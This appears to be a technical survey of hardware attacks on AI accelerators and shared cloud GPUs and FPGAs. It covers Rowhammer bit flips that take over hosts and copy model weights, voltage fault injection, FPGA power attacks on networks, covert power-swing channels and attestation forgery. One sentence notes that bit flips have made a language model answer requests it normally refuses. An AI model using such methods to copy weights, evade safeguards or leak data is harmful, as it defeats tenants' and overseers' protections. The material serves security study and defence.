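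| Emissions from the DPU | FPGA | Person near the machine, or its owner | Structure and schedule; also the customer's weights | Parts of the architecture and microarchitecture |
| Transistor ageing | FPGA board and rented cloud FPGA | Later tenant, or customer renting a design | Stored keys, weights or data | Constants inside a known circuit |

The instruction set can also be recovered, though outsiders have worked out its binary codes mostly from compiled programs. Timing tests show how long each instruction takes.

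None of these methods has recovered the RTL or layout of an AI chip. Many different circuits would produce the same delays, so measuring the delays can't identify the one the designer chose. A skilled rival could design a new circuit with the same cache sizes and instruction delays, but it would have to do most of the engineering itself. The factory process is even harder to recover, because a program's timings don't reveal the temperatures and etching steps that produced the transistors.

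## Can a tenant flip bits in a shared GPU's memory?

A tenant can flip bits in the memory of some shared GPUs. Researchers have used programs with no special privileges to flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of several NVIDIA cards, read other programs' data and take control of the whole server. All the attacks use Rowhammer, which flips bits by rapidly and repeatedly opening neighbouring memory rows. No one has published such an attack on a GPU with HBM, the memory in the chips that run the largest models.

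### How opening one row disturbs another

GPU memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in grids called banks, each with tens of thousands of rows. The RTX A6000, the workstation card in most of these experiments, has 384 banks. To read anything in a row, the memory chip opens the row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. This connects all the row's capacitors to the columns, and the chip copies their contents into a buffer. It has to close the row before opening another in the same bank.

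Capacitors leak charge, so the chip regularly reads each row and writes it back at full strength. GDDR6 refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, which normally leaves plenty of charge to tell a 1 from a 0.

Opening and closing a row makes the voltage on its wire rise and fall. Each swing makes neighbouring cells leak slightly faster, partly because electrons from the opened row drift into them. One opening removes very little charge, and the next refresh restores it. But if a program opens the row often enough between two refreshes, the weakest neighbouring cells lose so much charge that they read as the opposite value. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the checks on which addresses it may use don't stop the attack.

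In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues measured how many row openings it takes to flip a bit on an A6000. The weakest cells flipped after about 13,000 openings of one neighbouring row, or about 8,500 if the program alternated between the rows on both sides. Older DDR3 memory needed about 139,000. Newer cells flip more easily because they are smaller, so they hold less charge, and because they are packed more closely.

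A bank can open a new row about every 47 nanoseconds, or roughly 680,000 times in 32 milliseconds. That is 80 times as many openings as it takes to flip a bit in the weakest cells, so ordinary refresh is not enough protection.

The same weak cells tend to flip again under the same conditions, so an attacker can find them in advance. Flips also depend on the stored data. In one test by Hu and colleagues, 347 of 379 flips changed a 0 into a 1.

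### Targeted refresh and error correction

Memory makers added targeted refresh, in which the chip detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at a time. If an attacker also opens many decoy rows, the chip may refresh the decoys' neighbours and miss the rows the attacker is targeting. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this weakness to flip bits in about 30% of modern DDR4 modules, the memory used with ordinary processors.

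Manufacturers don't publish the rules for choosing which rows to refresh. Researchers have to infer them for each type of memory, and an attack that works on one type may fail on another. If researchers find no flips, the memory may be well protected, or they may have used the wrong attack.

The other standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits calculated from the data. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and in the usual code any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. The effect depends on how many bits flip in the same protected word:

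| Flips in one word | What the memory controller does |
|---|---|
| One | Finds the only valid combination one bit away and restores it |
| Two | Detects an error but can't tell which valid combination was the original |
| Three | May find a wrong combination one bit away, flip a fourth bit and report a successful repair |

On workstation cards such as the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. It is off by default, and some cloud providers leave it off.

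### From a damaged model to a hijacked server

*GPUHammer* (2025), by a team at the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The researchers tested an A6000, a laptop RTX 3080 and a cloud A100. They found eight bit flips across four of the A6000's memory banks and none on the other two GPUs. Each flip was in a different row, so ECC would have corrected them all.

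Even so, a single flip reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to 0.1%, according to The Hacker News (2025). One bit can do this because it can change the scale of a weight, one of the numbers the model uses in its calculations. In a common 16-bit format for storing fractions, five bits set the scale, and changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 makes the number 65,536 times as large. A weight that large overwhelms all the others that contribute to the same result.

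GPUHammer could damage a model but could not read any data. It also worked only if the victim's weights were stored in one of the few weak cells and the attacker's own data was in nearby rows.

In 2026 three teams instead attacked page tables, which control what memory each program can reach. An entry in a page table contains an address. If a bit flip changes that address to that of another of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can edit that second table like ordinary data. They can then read and write anything in the GPU's memory, whoever owns it.

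Most flips are no use for this, because they hit the wrong bit or are in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues could use only about 9% of theirs, so they needed many more flips than GPUHammer had produced. They got the extra flips partly by working out which rows are physically next to each other, since the order of addresses doesn't match the order of rows on the chip.

Their study was also the first to test many cards. Of 17 A6000s, 16 had bit flips, with an average of about 1,030 per gigabyte. GPUHammer's method gave 44 per gigabyte on the same cards. The 16 cards were the same model but ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so testing one card is a poor way to predict how vulnerable another is. Eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards had no flips.

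A page table entry also records whether its address is in the GPU's memory or the server's main memory. Hu and colleagues gained access to all of main memory by changing this setting. The attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, not including the time to find the weak cells beforehand.

The attack needed both ECC and the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. Machines' default settings leave it off, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

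In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also took over the host by corrupting page tables, again with the IOMMU off. They found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs*, so the problem is not limited to the A6000.

### Getting past the IOMMU

The third attack, GPUBreach, took over the host while the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of main memory, because the GPU's control processor writes messages for the driver there. Normally only NVIDIA's firmware and hardware write these messages, but an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write to the same memory.

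Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used such messages without checking them. In one, the driver read a message's length from the message itself and copied that much data, even if it didn't fit in the space set aside for it. The excess overwrote the driver's private data, which let the researchers change a few bytes of the operating system's memory and make themselves administrators.

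This last step exploited ordinary software bugs, which NVIDIA can fix by having the driver check what it receives. This would protect the host but not the GPU's memory, which the attacker controls before the driver is involved.

The researchers produced real bit flips on only one card, an A6000 with ECC off. They also tested the driver part of the attack on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080, using simulated flips because neither GPU produced any. That part worked on both, so the driver's weakness affects more GPUs than the A6000, but an attacker would need real flips to exploit it.

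### Why more flips defeat error correction

Until 2026, ECC would have stopped all the published attacks on GPUs, because two flips almost never landed in the same protected word. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier attacks had used most of their accesses to divert targeted refresh. When a program tried to access the rows that cause flips more frequently, the GPU combined the repeated requests into one. The researchers found a way to avoid this, and also found that the memory performs targeted refresh less often than earlier attackers had assumed.

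They tested four banks on each of four cards, for 24 hours per bank with ECC off, and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The highest figure is about two-thirds of the 550,000 per gigabyte that researchers have reached on DDR4 memory. Because flips were so common, the page-table attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, including the search for a suitable flip. With GPUHammer's method, the same attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

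A simple estimate shows why so many flips are a problem for ECC. Suppose *n* flips land at random among *W* protected words. The flips form about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in *W* chance of landing in the same word:

expected double flips ≈ n²/2W

On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, the four banks hold 256 MB. At 16 bytes per word, that is about 16.8 million words. The researchers found 94,389 flips there, so the formula predicts about 265 double flips. They found 306. The other cards also came close to the estimate:

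| Card | Memory tested | Flips | Double flips expected | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 256 MB | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 512 MB | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 256 MB | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 256 MB | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

All four cards had slightly more double flips than expected, perhaps because weak cells are not spread quite evenly, but chance alone explains most of the double flips. Ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips, because the formula squares the number of flips. GPUHammer's eight flips had about a one in a million chance of including a double flip, so ECC understandably seemed sufficient in 2025.

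Triple flips are much rarer. The same reasoning gives an expected count of *n*³/6*W*², or about 0.5 for the A5000, where the researchers found two. They tested only about 1% of that card's memory, so if the rest is similar, the whole card would have around 29,000 double flips and perhaps a couple of hundred triple ones.

### Taking over a GPU with ECC on

The researchers rented three of the cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn on ECC, so they could test ECC only on their own A6000. In four banks with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one three-bit flip that it wrongly reported as repaired.

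NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that the A6000 uses 8 check bits for every 128 bits (16 bytes) of data. That can't be exactly right, because correcting any one flipped bit and detecting any two in 128 bits takes at least 9 check bits. Either the real code misses some double flips or the arrangement is more complicated. The takeover doesn't depend on this detail, since the researchers tested it on the actual hardware.

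The researchers could take over the host even when the system detected the error. After a double flip, the system takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the GPU, and the GPU can still use the corrupted page table until then. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to make themselves administrators of the host. This worked only with the IOMMU off, because the method that gets past the IOMMU didn't fit easily into such a short time.

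The system kept running normally after the triple flip, so there was no time limit. The researchers could then use the GPUBreach method to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This result is based on only one triple flip on one card, though the A5000 figures suggest that some cards would have many more.

ECC still makes the attack much harder. Finding suitable double and triple flips took about four days, whereas the whole attack took about a minute on the same A6000 without ECC. The attacker was the only user of the GPU, which made it easy to predict where the driver would put each page table. Another tenant's work would probably make the placement less predictable.

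Crashing the GPU is much easier than taking it over. On the A6000, the researchers caused about one unrepairable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. They estimate from published repair times for cloud machines that this would put a server out of action for about 5.5 hours a day.

Each such error also makes the card permanently retire a row of memory, and each bank has only eight spare rows. The ninth error in one bank marked the A6000 as defective after 18 hours of hammering. A tenant who rents a whole GPU could do this kind of damage without access to anyone else's data.

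NVIDIA updated its security guidance in August 2026, according to CyberInsider (2026).

### Is data-centre memory safe?

Rowhammer can also affect HBM, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work that found it in HBM2 chips. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a related effect, in which repeatedly opening a row disturbs cells in the same columns, even many rows away. With refresh turned off, four HBM2 chips had 1.6 times as many bit flips after one second of this as when left idle, and 2.4 times as many after four seconds. A working GPU refreshes its memory far more often than once a second, so a tenant could not recreate those conditions.

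No one has reported bit flips on a complete GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found none on an A100, which uses HBM2e. GPUThor tried a stronger method on one gigabyte of an A30's HBM2 memory and also found none, but it did not test the A100.

None of the five teams reported testing a GPU with HBM3, the type of memory in the H100. Each HBM3 chip has its own ECC, with 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, nearly twice the A6000's ratio. The GPU adds its own ECC on top. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can also confine an unrepairable error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for one tenant to crash another's job.

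These protections don't rule out an attack. Researchers have bypassed the ECC inside DDR5 chips, and Lin and colleagues expect HBM3 to be vulnerable to several flips in one word as well. Negative results can also go out of date quickly. Four banks of an A6000 produced eight flips in the 2025 study and more than 57,000 in the 2026 one.

News reports can make the problem seem wider than it is. The report that Schneier quotes describes attacks on two cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The A100 is also an Ampere card, but unlike those two, it does not use GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA's security notice lists the generations that include the H100 and B200 among those that may be affected, but this is a precaution and does not mean that anyone has flipped bits in them.

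### Which shared GPUs are at risk?

The experiments best match a server where several customers' containers share one GPU and one driver. These containers also share the GPU's memory and the host's operating system, so an attacker in one of them could read the other customers' data on the GPU and then take over the machine. Providers who share an A6000 this way with ECC off are most at risk.

A tenant who rents a whole GPU with a virtual machine gains much less. The GPU's memory holds no other customer's data, and the attack takes over the tenant's own operating system. The provider relies on the IOMMU to keep the GPU out of other virtual machines' memory. GPUBreach misused memory that the IOMMU already allowed the GPU to reach, so it did not break that barrier.

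Large clouds mainly let strangers share a GPU by dividing it into virtual GPUs, but researchers have not found flips on the cards that these clouds divide. The GPUThor study found none on the L4 or the A10. None of the five teams reported testing AMD's Radeon Pro V710 or the RTX PRO 6000, whose newer GDDR7 memory has ECC inside each chip. AMD's *GPUHammer* page recommends ECC for the company's GDDR6 cards, but GPUThor has since weakened that defence on NVIDIA's.

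GPUBreach also relies on unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and main memory. NVIDIA disables it when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, which stops GPUBreach in its published form. But Hu and colleagues placed their page tables without unified memory, so providers shouldn't rely on disabling it as a defence. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect as unknown on GPUs divided by MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning.

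### What the attacker can read and change

Rowhammer can expose a model far faster than power analysis. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied the weights of language models with about seven billion parameters out of another program's memory in about a minute and a half, whereas ten days of power measurements on a Jetson board had yielded fewer than 10,000 parameters. An attacker who can read the memory gets the exact weights without having to infer them. The researchers used the copies only to identify which of four model families each model belonged to, but an attacker could keep the weights.

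Encryption keys were harder to get, because they stayed in the GPU's memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The researchers recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A service that uses the same key for a long time would be at more risk, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The attacker can also change the programs running on the GPU. Lin and colleagues altered one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, and the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models' running time changed by less than 7%. Their weights remained intact, so checking the weights for tampering would not have revealed the attack. Other researchers have flipped bits in a language model's weights to make it answer requests it would normally refuse.

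None of this reveals the chip's layout or RTL, because neither is stored in the GPU's memory. An attacker would find NVIDIA's compiled libraries in the GPU's memory and NVIDIA's driver and firmware in the server's main memory, but anyone can download these.

A server with a cloud company's own accelerators could hold more, such as unpublished driver or compiler code for a TPU. But these chips generally use HBM, and none of the five teams attacked them. An attacker who took over a rented server would still have to break into Google's corporate network, which held the detailed specifications that Linwei Ding copied.

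## Can a tenant cause faults through the power supply?

A drop in supply voltage or a clock that runs too fast can make a chip calculate a wrong answer from correct data, whereas Rowhammer changes bits stored in memory. Researchers have caused such errors in GPUs and FPGAs, but only by controlling the host machine's software or by sharing an FPGA with the victim, which large clouds don't normally allow. The faults mostly corrupted the victim's results. A few attacks used wrong results to work out encryption keys, but none recovered a model or a chip design.

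### Why a late signal causes an error

A chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small storage cells called flip-flops take in new values and send them through logic gates to the next flip-flops, which read the results at the next tick. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for a correct result. Leaving out a small constant, it is:

clock period ≥ flip-flop delay + longest delay through the gates + setup time

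The setup time is how long a signal must hold steady before the next flip-flop reads it. A 1 GHz clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds. If the three delays are 50, 850 and 50 picoseconds, they total 950, which leaves 50 to spare. Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a voltage drop slows them by 10%, the total rises to 1,035 picoseconds, so the signal misses the tick and the next flip-flop keeps its old value. Raising the clock to 1.1 GHz at normal voltage also causes an error, because the period shrinks to 909 picoseconds.

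When the supply voltage drops, the slowest paths in a circuit fail first. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues could cause errors in multiplications but not in additions on Intel processors, probably because a multiplication passes through more gates. This matters for AI accelerators because they spend most of their time multiplying.

### Changing the voltage from software

Processors save energy by lowering their voltage and clock speed when they have little to do, and privileged software can choose the settings. Tang and colleagues exploited this control on a Nexus 6 phone. Their malicious driver chose settings beyond the processor's limits, and the resulting faults let them extract an encryption key from the phone's protected area and load their own code into it.

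Murdock and colleagues attacked Intel's SGX, which runs a program in an encrypted "enclave" meant to be safe even from the machine's operating system. Briefly lowering the processor's voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts caused faults that let them recover complete AES and RSA keys. SGX's memory check doesn't detect these faults because they happen inside the processor, before the result reaches memory. It does detect Rowhammer, which alters memory directly, and the processor then halts.

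A single faulty signature can reveal an RSA key. The public key includes the product of two secret primes. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for each prime and then combine the halves. For example, in a toy key where the product is 55 and the public exponent is 3, the correct signature for the message 2 is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. A fault in one half might produce 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes.

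Plundervolt required administrator access to the host, which a tenant in a virtual machine doesn't have. A hypervisor could in principle give a virtual machine control of the voltage, but Murdock and colleagues found no real configuration that did. The one Xeon server processor they tried did not respond to the voltage setting. The attack therefore mattered mainly to customers who relied on SGX to protect them from the provider.

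Intel closed the interface in December 2019 with updates that locked the voltage to its default, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. Intel also changed SGX's attestation, the signed statement by which a chip proves what firmware it runs, so customers can check that the voltage control is off before they send any secrets. The updates don't stop someone who attaches equipment to the board and sets the voltage directly.

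Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to GPUs in *Lightning*. They assumed a cloud whose hypervisor can't read customers' memory but still controls the GPU's driver, and through it the voltage and clock speed. The attacker is therefore the provider, or someone who has taken over its hypervisor. They imitated such a cloud on Windows computers with three consumer NVIDIA GPUs and attacked four image-recognition models.

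Random faults did little harm, reducing accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on one card, a GTX 1650. Ten faults timed to hit the most important intermediate results reduced average accuracy from about 98% to 31%, or to 37% when the attacker chose the targets without knowing the input image. In another test, faults made a model that reads handwritten digits give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice 68% of the time.

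To find the best targets, the attacker has to run the victim's model and see what each flipped bit would do. Qiu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't access the victim's weights. Both can be true only if the attacker has a copy of the model from elsewhere, perhaps because the customer uses a public model.

Lightning corrupts results without revealing the model or its inputs. Voltage faults on a GPU could still threaten encryption keys, and Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on AES running on an AMD GPU. They recommend that GPU hardware reject unsafe combinations of voltage and clock speed, because an attacker who controls the driver could bypass a check in it. They report no fix from NVIDIA and did not test data-centre GPUs. A tenant who rents a whole GPU may control its driver, but would disturb only their own work.

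### Drawing current on a shared FPGA

A tenant on a shared FPGA can briefly slow a neighbour's logic without access to the voltage settings, by loading a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of current through the shared power wiring. Cloud providers screen customers' designs for the best-known circuits of this kind, but two teams built versions that pass the standard design check.

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) attacked LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, on a PYNQ-Z1 development board. Their attacker knew nothing about the network in advance. A voltage sensor on the FPGA showed which layer was running, and the attack circuit then drew current in 10-nanosecond bursts. The network's normal accuracy was 96.17%. Aiming 4,500 bursts at its second convolutional layer lowered accuracy by up to 14%, much more than bursts at random times did.

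That layer was vulnerable partly because its multipliers ran at twice the clock speed of the surrounding logic, which left signals less time to arrive. Some multipliers gave random errors, while others repeated their previous result and produced the correct one a cycle later. Another layer ran for longer, but faults there reduced accuracy less, probably because its long sums absorbed many of the late results.

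*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) disturbed the weights on their way from external memory to the FPGA. The weights arrive in small packages, one per clock cycle. If a voltage drop delays one package, the receiver may read it twice and miss the next, so the network runs with some wrong weights. On a ZCU104 board, the attack succeeded in 85% of attempts with a type of circuit that cloud design checks can detect, and in 59% with a version that passes the checks.

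Choosing the right packages mattered more than causing many faults. In one comparison, 100 randomly chosen faults reduced a network's accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%. Rakin and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that tries a fault, looks at the victim's answers and keeps the most damaging choices. It needs no knowledge of the weights. They measured these results on the board:

| Victim network | Attacker's aim | Faults | Result |
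|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image recognition) | Misidentify ostriches | 26 | Every ostrich misidentified; overall accuracy down from 73% to 47% |
| YOLOv2 (object detection) | Miss people | 20 | Precision score for people down from 0.60 to 0.05 |
| YOLOv2 | Miss everything | 30 | Average precision score down from 0.43 to 0.06 |
| YOLOv2, using the circuit that passes design checks | Miss everything | 63 | Average precision score down from 0.43 to 0.14 |

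Rakin and colleagues also report that a single fault reduced the accuracy of another network, MobileNetV2, from 71% to 0.2%. In that case the attacker knew all the weights, and the researchers do not say that they measured the result on the board.

The small fault counts also don't include the search for each fault. The program runs 100 rounds of trials to choose one fault, so the 26 faults against ResNet-50 took at least 2,600 rounds. The board needed 0.588 seconds per image, so the search would take at least 25 minutes, during which the attacker has to keep querying the victim's network. The faults don't change the copy of the weights in external memory, so the attacker must also repeat the faults whenever the FPGA reloads the weights.

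Sending the weights in a new random order each time limited the damage. With shuffling, a network still had 53% accuracy after 180 faults, compared with 11% after 28 faults without it. However, Rakin and colleagues cite work in which shuffling reduced throughput by a factor of up to 3.7, and they expect the defense to fail against an attacker who knows the order.

Neither attack steals the victim's weights or inputs, although DeepStrike's sensor shows when each layer runs. Encryption keys are more at risk. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which one tenant of a shared FPGA caused errors in another tenant's AES circuit and worked out the key from the faulty output.

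The ZCU104 has the same FPGA structure as the chips in Amazon's F1 machines, so the physical effect would probably occur there too, but neither team tested it on a commercial cloud.

### Making a data centre's power swing

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), a paper for the hardware-security conference CHES, investigates whether a tenant could disturb the power supply of a whole data centre. An ordinary tenant can make a GPU's power use swing by running a program that alternates between heavy and light work. The researchers measured the effect on six GPU models. A purpose-built program made an A100's power use swing by 135 watts, 5,000 times a second, and an RTX 4090's by 248 watts, 6,000 times a second. Altering a normal language-model training job produced larger but slower swings, and a provider would find these harder to distinguish from legitimate use.

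Such swings can be a problem because computers draw nearly constant power for a given workload. When the researchers lowered the voltage supplied to a room of about 100 GPUs from 225 to 195 volts, its power draw changed by only about 1%, so the current must have risen by about 15%. Extra current pulls the voltage down further. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can amplify disturbances at certain frequencies.

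The most alarming results come from simulations:

| Result | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Power swings of 103 to 355 watts per GPU | Measured | Single GPUs of six models |
| Distorted current, and voltage ripple inside the backup power unit up from 0.45% to 2.82% | Measured | Test system with six GPUs and a total load of about 8 kW |
| Current distortion of 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%, and oscillations that grow instead of dying out | Simulated | 1,000 GPUs on a 1 MW local grid with 90% of its power from inverters |
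| Loss of 81% of the load in a chain of failures | Simulated | Model of the European transmission network |

In the test system, the servers' own power supplies absorbed much of the fast swing. The backup power unit turned some of the rest into slower disturbances, which reached the grid side. The experiment shows that a GPU program can distort the current outside the server, but it does not show that such a program can make a data centre's supply unstable.

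The 1,000-GPU simulation assumes that every GPU's power draw rises and falls at exactly the same moment. The printed formula for the simulated GPU load ranges from −150 kW to 250 kW, and a negative load would mean that the GPUs feed power back into the grid. If the simulation used this formula, its 400 kW swing was about twice what 1,000 RTX 3090s could produce with the purpose-built program, based on the measurements of that model.

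Keeping 1,000 machines in step is hard at these speeds. If their timing errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each GPU's power varies as a smooth wave of frequency *f*, the share of the combined swing that remains is:

remaining share = e^(−2π²f²σ²)

Timing errors of 100 microseconds leave about 45% of the swing at 2,000 swings a second, and less than 1% at 5,000. Ji and colleagues put the loss at only about 20% at 2,000 swings a second, perhaps because they counted how far the peaks fall but not how far the troughs rise. They suggest adding more GPUs to make up for poor timing. That could work at the lower speed, but at the higher one the attacker would need more than 100 times as many.

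Money is less of an obstacle, since 1,000 GPUs rent for between $390 and $2,990 an hour at the prices the paper cites. The GPUs would also have to share a local power supply, which is made easier because cloud schedulers often place the GPUs of one large job close together. The European simulation is much further from anything a tenant could do. It starts with a disturbance equal to 2% of the network's load. If that load is around 300 GW, the disturbance is 6 GW, and producing it with GPUs alone would take about 30 million RTX 3090s.

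Bit2Watt would disrupt other tenants' work if it tripped a circuit breaker, but it would not give the attacker their data. Ordinary monitoring might miss the cause because the rack meters that Ji and colleagues examined take only one reading a second. Sensors on the power lines detected the attack much better.

The researchers also used the swings as a covert channel. A program on a GPU switched between two swing rates to represent 0s and 1s, and a nearby antenna picked up the resulting radio signal. They sent 50 bits without error at 100 bits a second. At that rate, a program planted in a victim's machine could send out a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds, but would need about 35 years to send a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights.

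## What can an attacker learn with the chip in hand?

Someone with physical access to a chip, such as a data-centre technician, a thief or a customer who bought it, can attach equipment to its circuit board, restart the chip as often as they like and eventually cut it open. Researchers with cheap equipment have taken over the start-up of server processors and extracted their keys, and others have read encrypted FPGA designs. Imaging a chip's layers can in principle reveal its whole layout, but nobody appears to have published this for a leading AI accelerator, and these chips are so large that it would take a lot of work.

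### Making a processor accept the wrong key

On AMD's Epyc server CPUs, a small separate core called the AMD Secure Processor checks the firmware's signature at start-up. Its first program, which is permanently built into the chip, reads a public key from a memory chip on the circuit board, calculates the key's hash (a short fingerprint) and compares it with a hash stored in the processor. If the hashes match, the core uses the key to check the signatures on the rest of the firmware. If someone has swapped the key, the hashes differ and the processor stops.

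Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, got past this check by briefly lowering the voltage during the comparison. They had already put their own key on the memory chip, along with firmware signed to match it. The voltage drop caused an error that made the core accept their key, and from then on it treated their firmware as AMD's. They controlled the voltage through the wires between the processor and its voltage regulator. An earlier attack, VoltPillager, used the same kind of access against Intel's SGX.

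The equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for programming the memory chip. Almost every attempt failed, but the attacker could restart the processor and try again every 3.14 seconds. The last column below is the average number of attempts per success multiplied by 3.14 seconds.

| Processor | Successes with the best settings | Success rate | Implied average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
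| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 6 in about 3,050 attempts (36 in 18,309) | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 6 in 3,467 attempts | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 6 in 4,653 attempts | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 minutes for a success on the oldest processor and 46.5 minutes on the newest, with successes coming at irregular intervals. An average over six successes is rough, but an attacker needs only one. They prepared the newest processor for the attack in less than four hours.

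### Which secrets the attack exposed

These CPUs support SEV, AMD's form of confidential computing, which encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that only the Secure Processor can access. A malicious administrator could attack the server that hosts a customer's virtual machine and install firmware that doesn't enforce the customer's ban on debugging. The firmware then decrypts the virtual machine's memory on request. The researchers demonstrated this on a Zen 2 system. The customer's attestation check still passes, because it measures the virtual machine's starting contents and doesn't detect the altered firmware.

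An administrator could also attack without touching the victim's machine. Every processor contains a secret from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports. The administrator can buy a processor, extract its secret at home and use the derived key to sign false reports. These can lead a customer to trust software that the administrator controls, and that software then receives the key to the virtual machine's memory. The attack requires access to the provider's management system but not to its server room.

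With Zen 3, AMD tried to limit the damage from a leaked key by tying the key to the firmware's version number, so that an update would make the old key useless. In simplified form, the processor starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it once for each step down:

secret for version *v* = the starting secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

Nobody can practically reverse the hash, so a secret leaked from version 10 reveals version 9's secret but not version 11's. However, the processor reads the version number from the firmware file, and the researchers set that number to 255 in their file. They obtained the starting secrets and derived valid keys for every possible version.

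The attack also exposed some of AMD's own firmware. AMD encrypts much of the Zen 3 firmware, and the main decryption key sits in a part of the chip that no program can read. The researchers' program could still use that part to decrypt the next key in the chain. They used that key to read the firmware and work out how the processor derives its attestation keys. AMD distributes the same firmware to many customers, so an attacker needs to buy only one processor to do this. The firmware describes how the security core behaves but doesn't contain its circuit design.

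All the chips in this study were CPUs. Buhren and Krachenfels cite an NVIDIA patent for a circuit that detects sudden voltage drops, so NVIDIA's engineers have evidently considered the threat. Nobody appears to have published the same attack on a data-centre GPU. If it worked, the owner of one GPU might be able to forge its attestation reports or study functions that NVIDIA's firmware normally blocks. A technician who only wanted a tenant's data might find it easier to tap the wires between processor and memory, a method that has defeated some confidential-computing systems.

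### Reading an encrypted FPGA design

An FPGA loads its bitstream every time it powers up, usually from a separate memory chip, where anyone holding the board can copy it. Manufacturers therefore let designers encrypt the bitstream with a key stored inside the FPGA. The design may represent several hundred person-years of work, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine* (Hettwer, Leger and colleagues, 2021).

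In 2020 researchers in Germany announced Starbleed, a way to read encrypted bitstreams on FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. eeNews Europe's *Starbleed vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs* lists the affected chips as the four 7-series families and the older Virtex-6. The cause is a design flaw, so the attack requires no measurement of power or radiation. These FPGAs use a common method of encryption in which each block depends on the one before:

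decrypted block = output of the cipher for this block ⊕ previous encrypted block

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Flipping a bit in one encrypted block flips the bit in the same position in the next decrypted block. An attacker who knows what a command in the file says can therefore change it without knowing the key. Hettwer and colleagues name two further weaknesses. The FPGA decrypts the file before checking that it is genuine, and some of its registers keep their contents when they should be cleared. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker use the FPGA to decrypt its own design piece by piece.

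The Hacker News (2020) reported that the Starbleed attack requires only access to the FPGA's configuration interface, not sophisticated tools, and that in some systems an attacker could reach that interface over a network. Horst Goertz Institute's *Critical Starbleed vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* quotes Christof Paar, one of the discoverers, as saying that only replacing the chip fixes the vulnerability.

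Starbleed recovers the design but not the key. Power analysis had already recovered the key on several Xilinx families. Hettwer and colleagues describe an attack on the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5 that had to test 2³² (about 4.3 billion) guesses at a time, using GPUs. The same research group later reduced this to 2⁸ (256) by holding some of the encrypted input constant. Xilinx had put the same decryption circuit into several families, so the attack worked on a large number of chips.

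Xilinx's next generation, UltraScale+, is much harder to attack. Its most secure setting decrypts only files with a valid signature, so Starbleed doesn't work and an attacker can't choose the inputs. Designers can also split the bitstream into chunks and encrypt each with a different key. As a rule of thumb, an attack needs about 28/ρ² different inputs, where ρ is the correlation, so a chunk of 256 blocks provides enough only if ρ is above about 0.33. Smaller chunks are safer but make the file larger and start-up slower, and Xilinx had not published a safe size.

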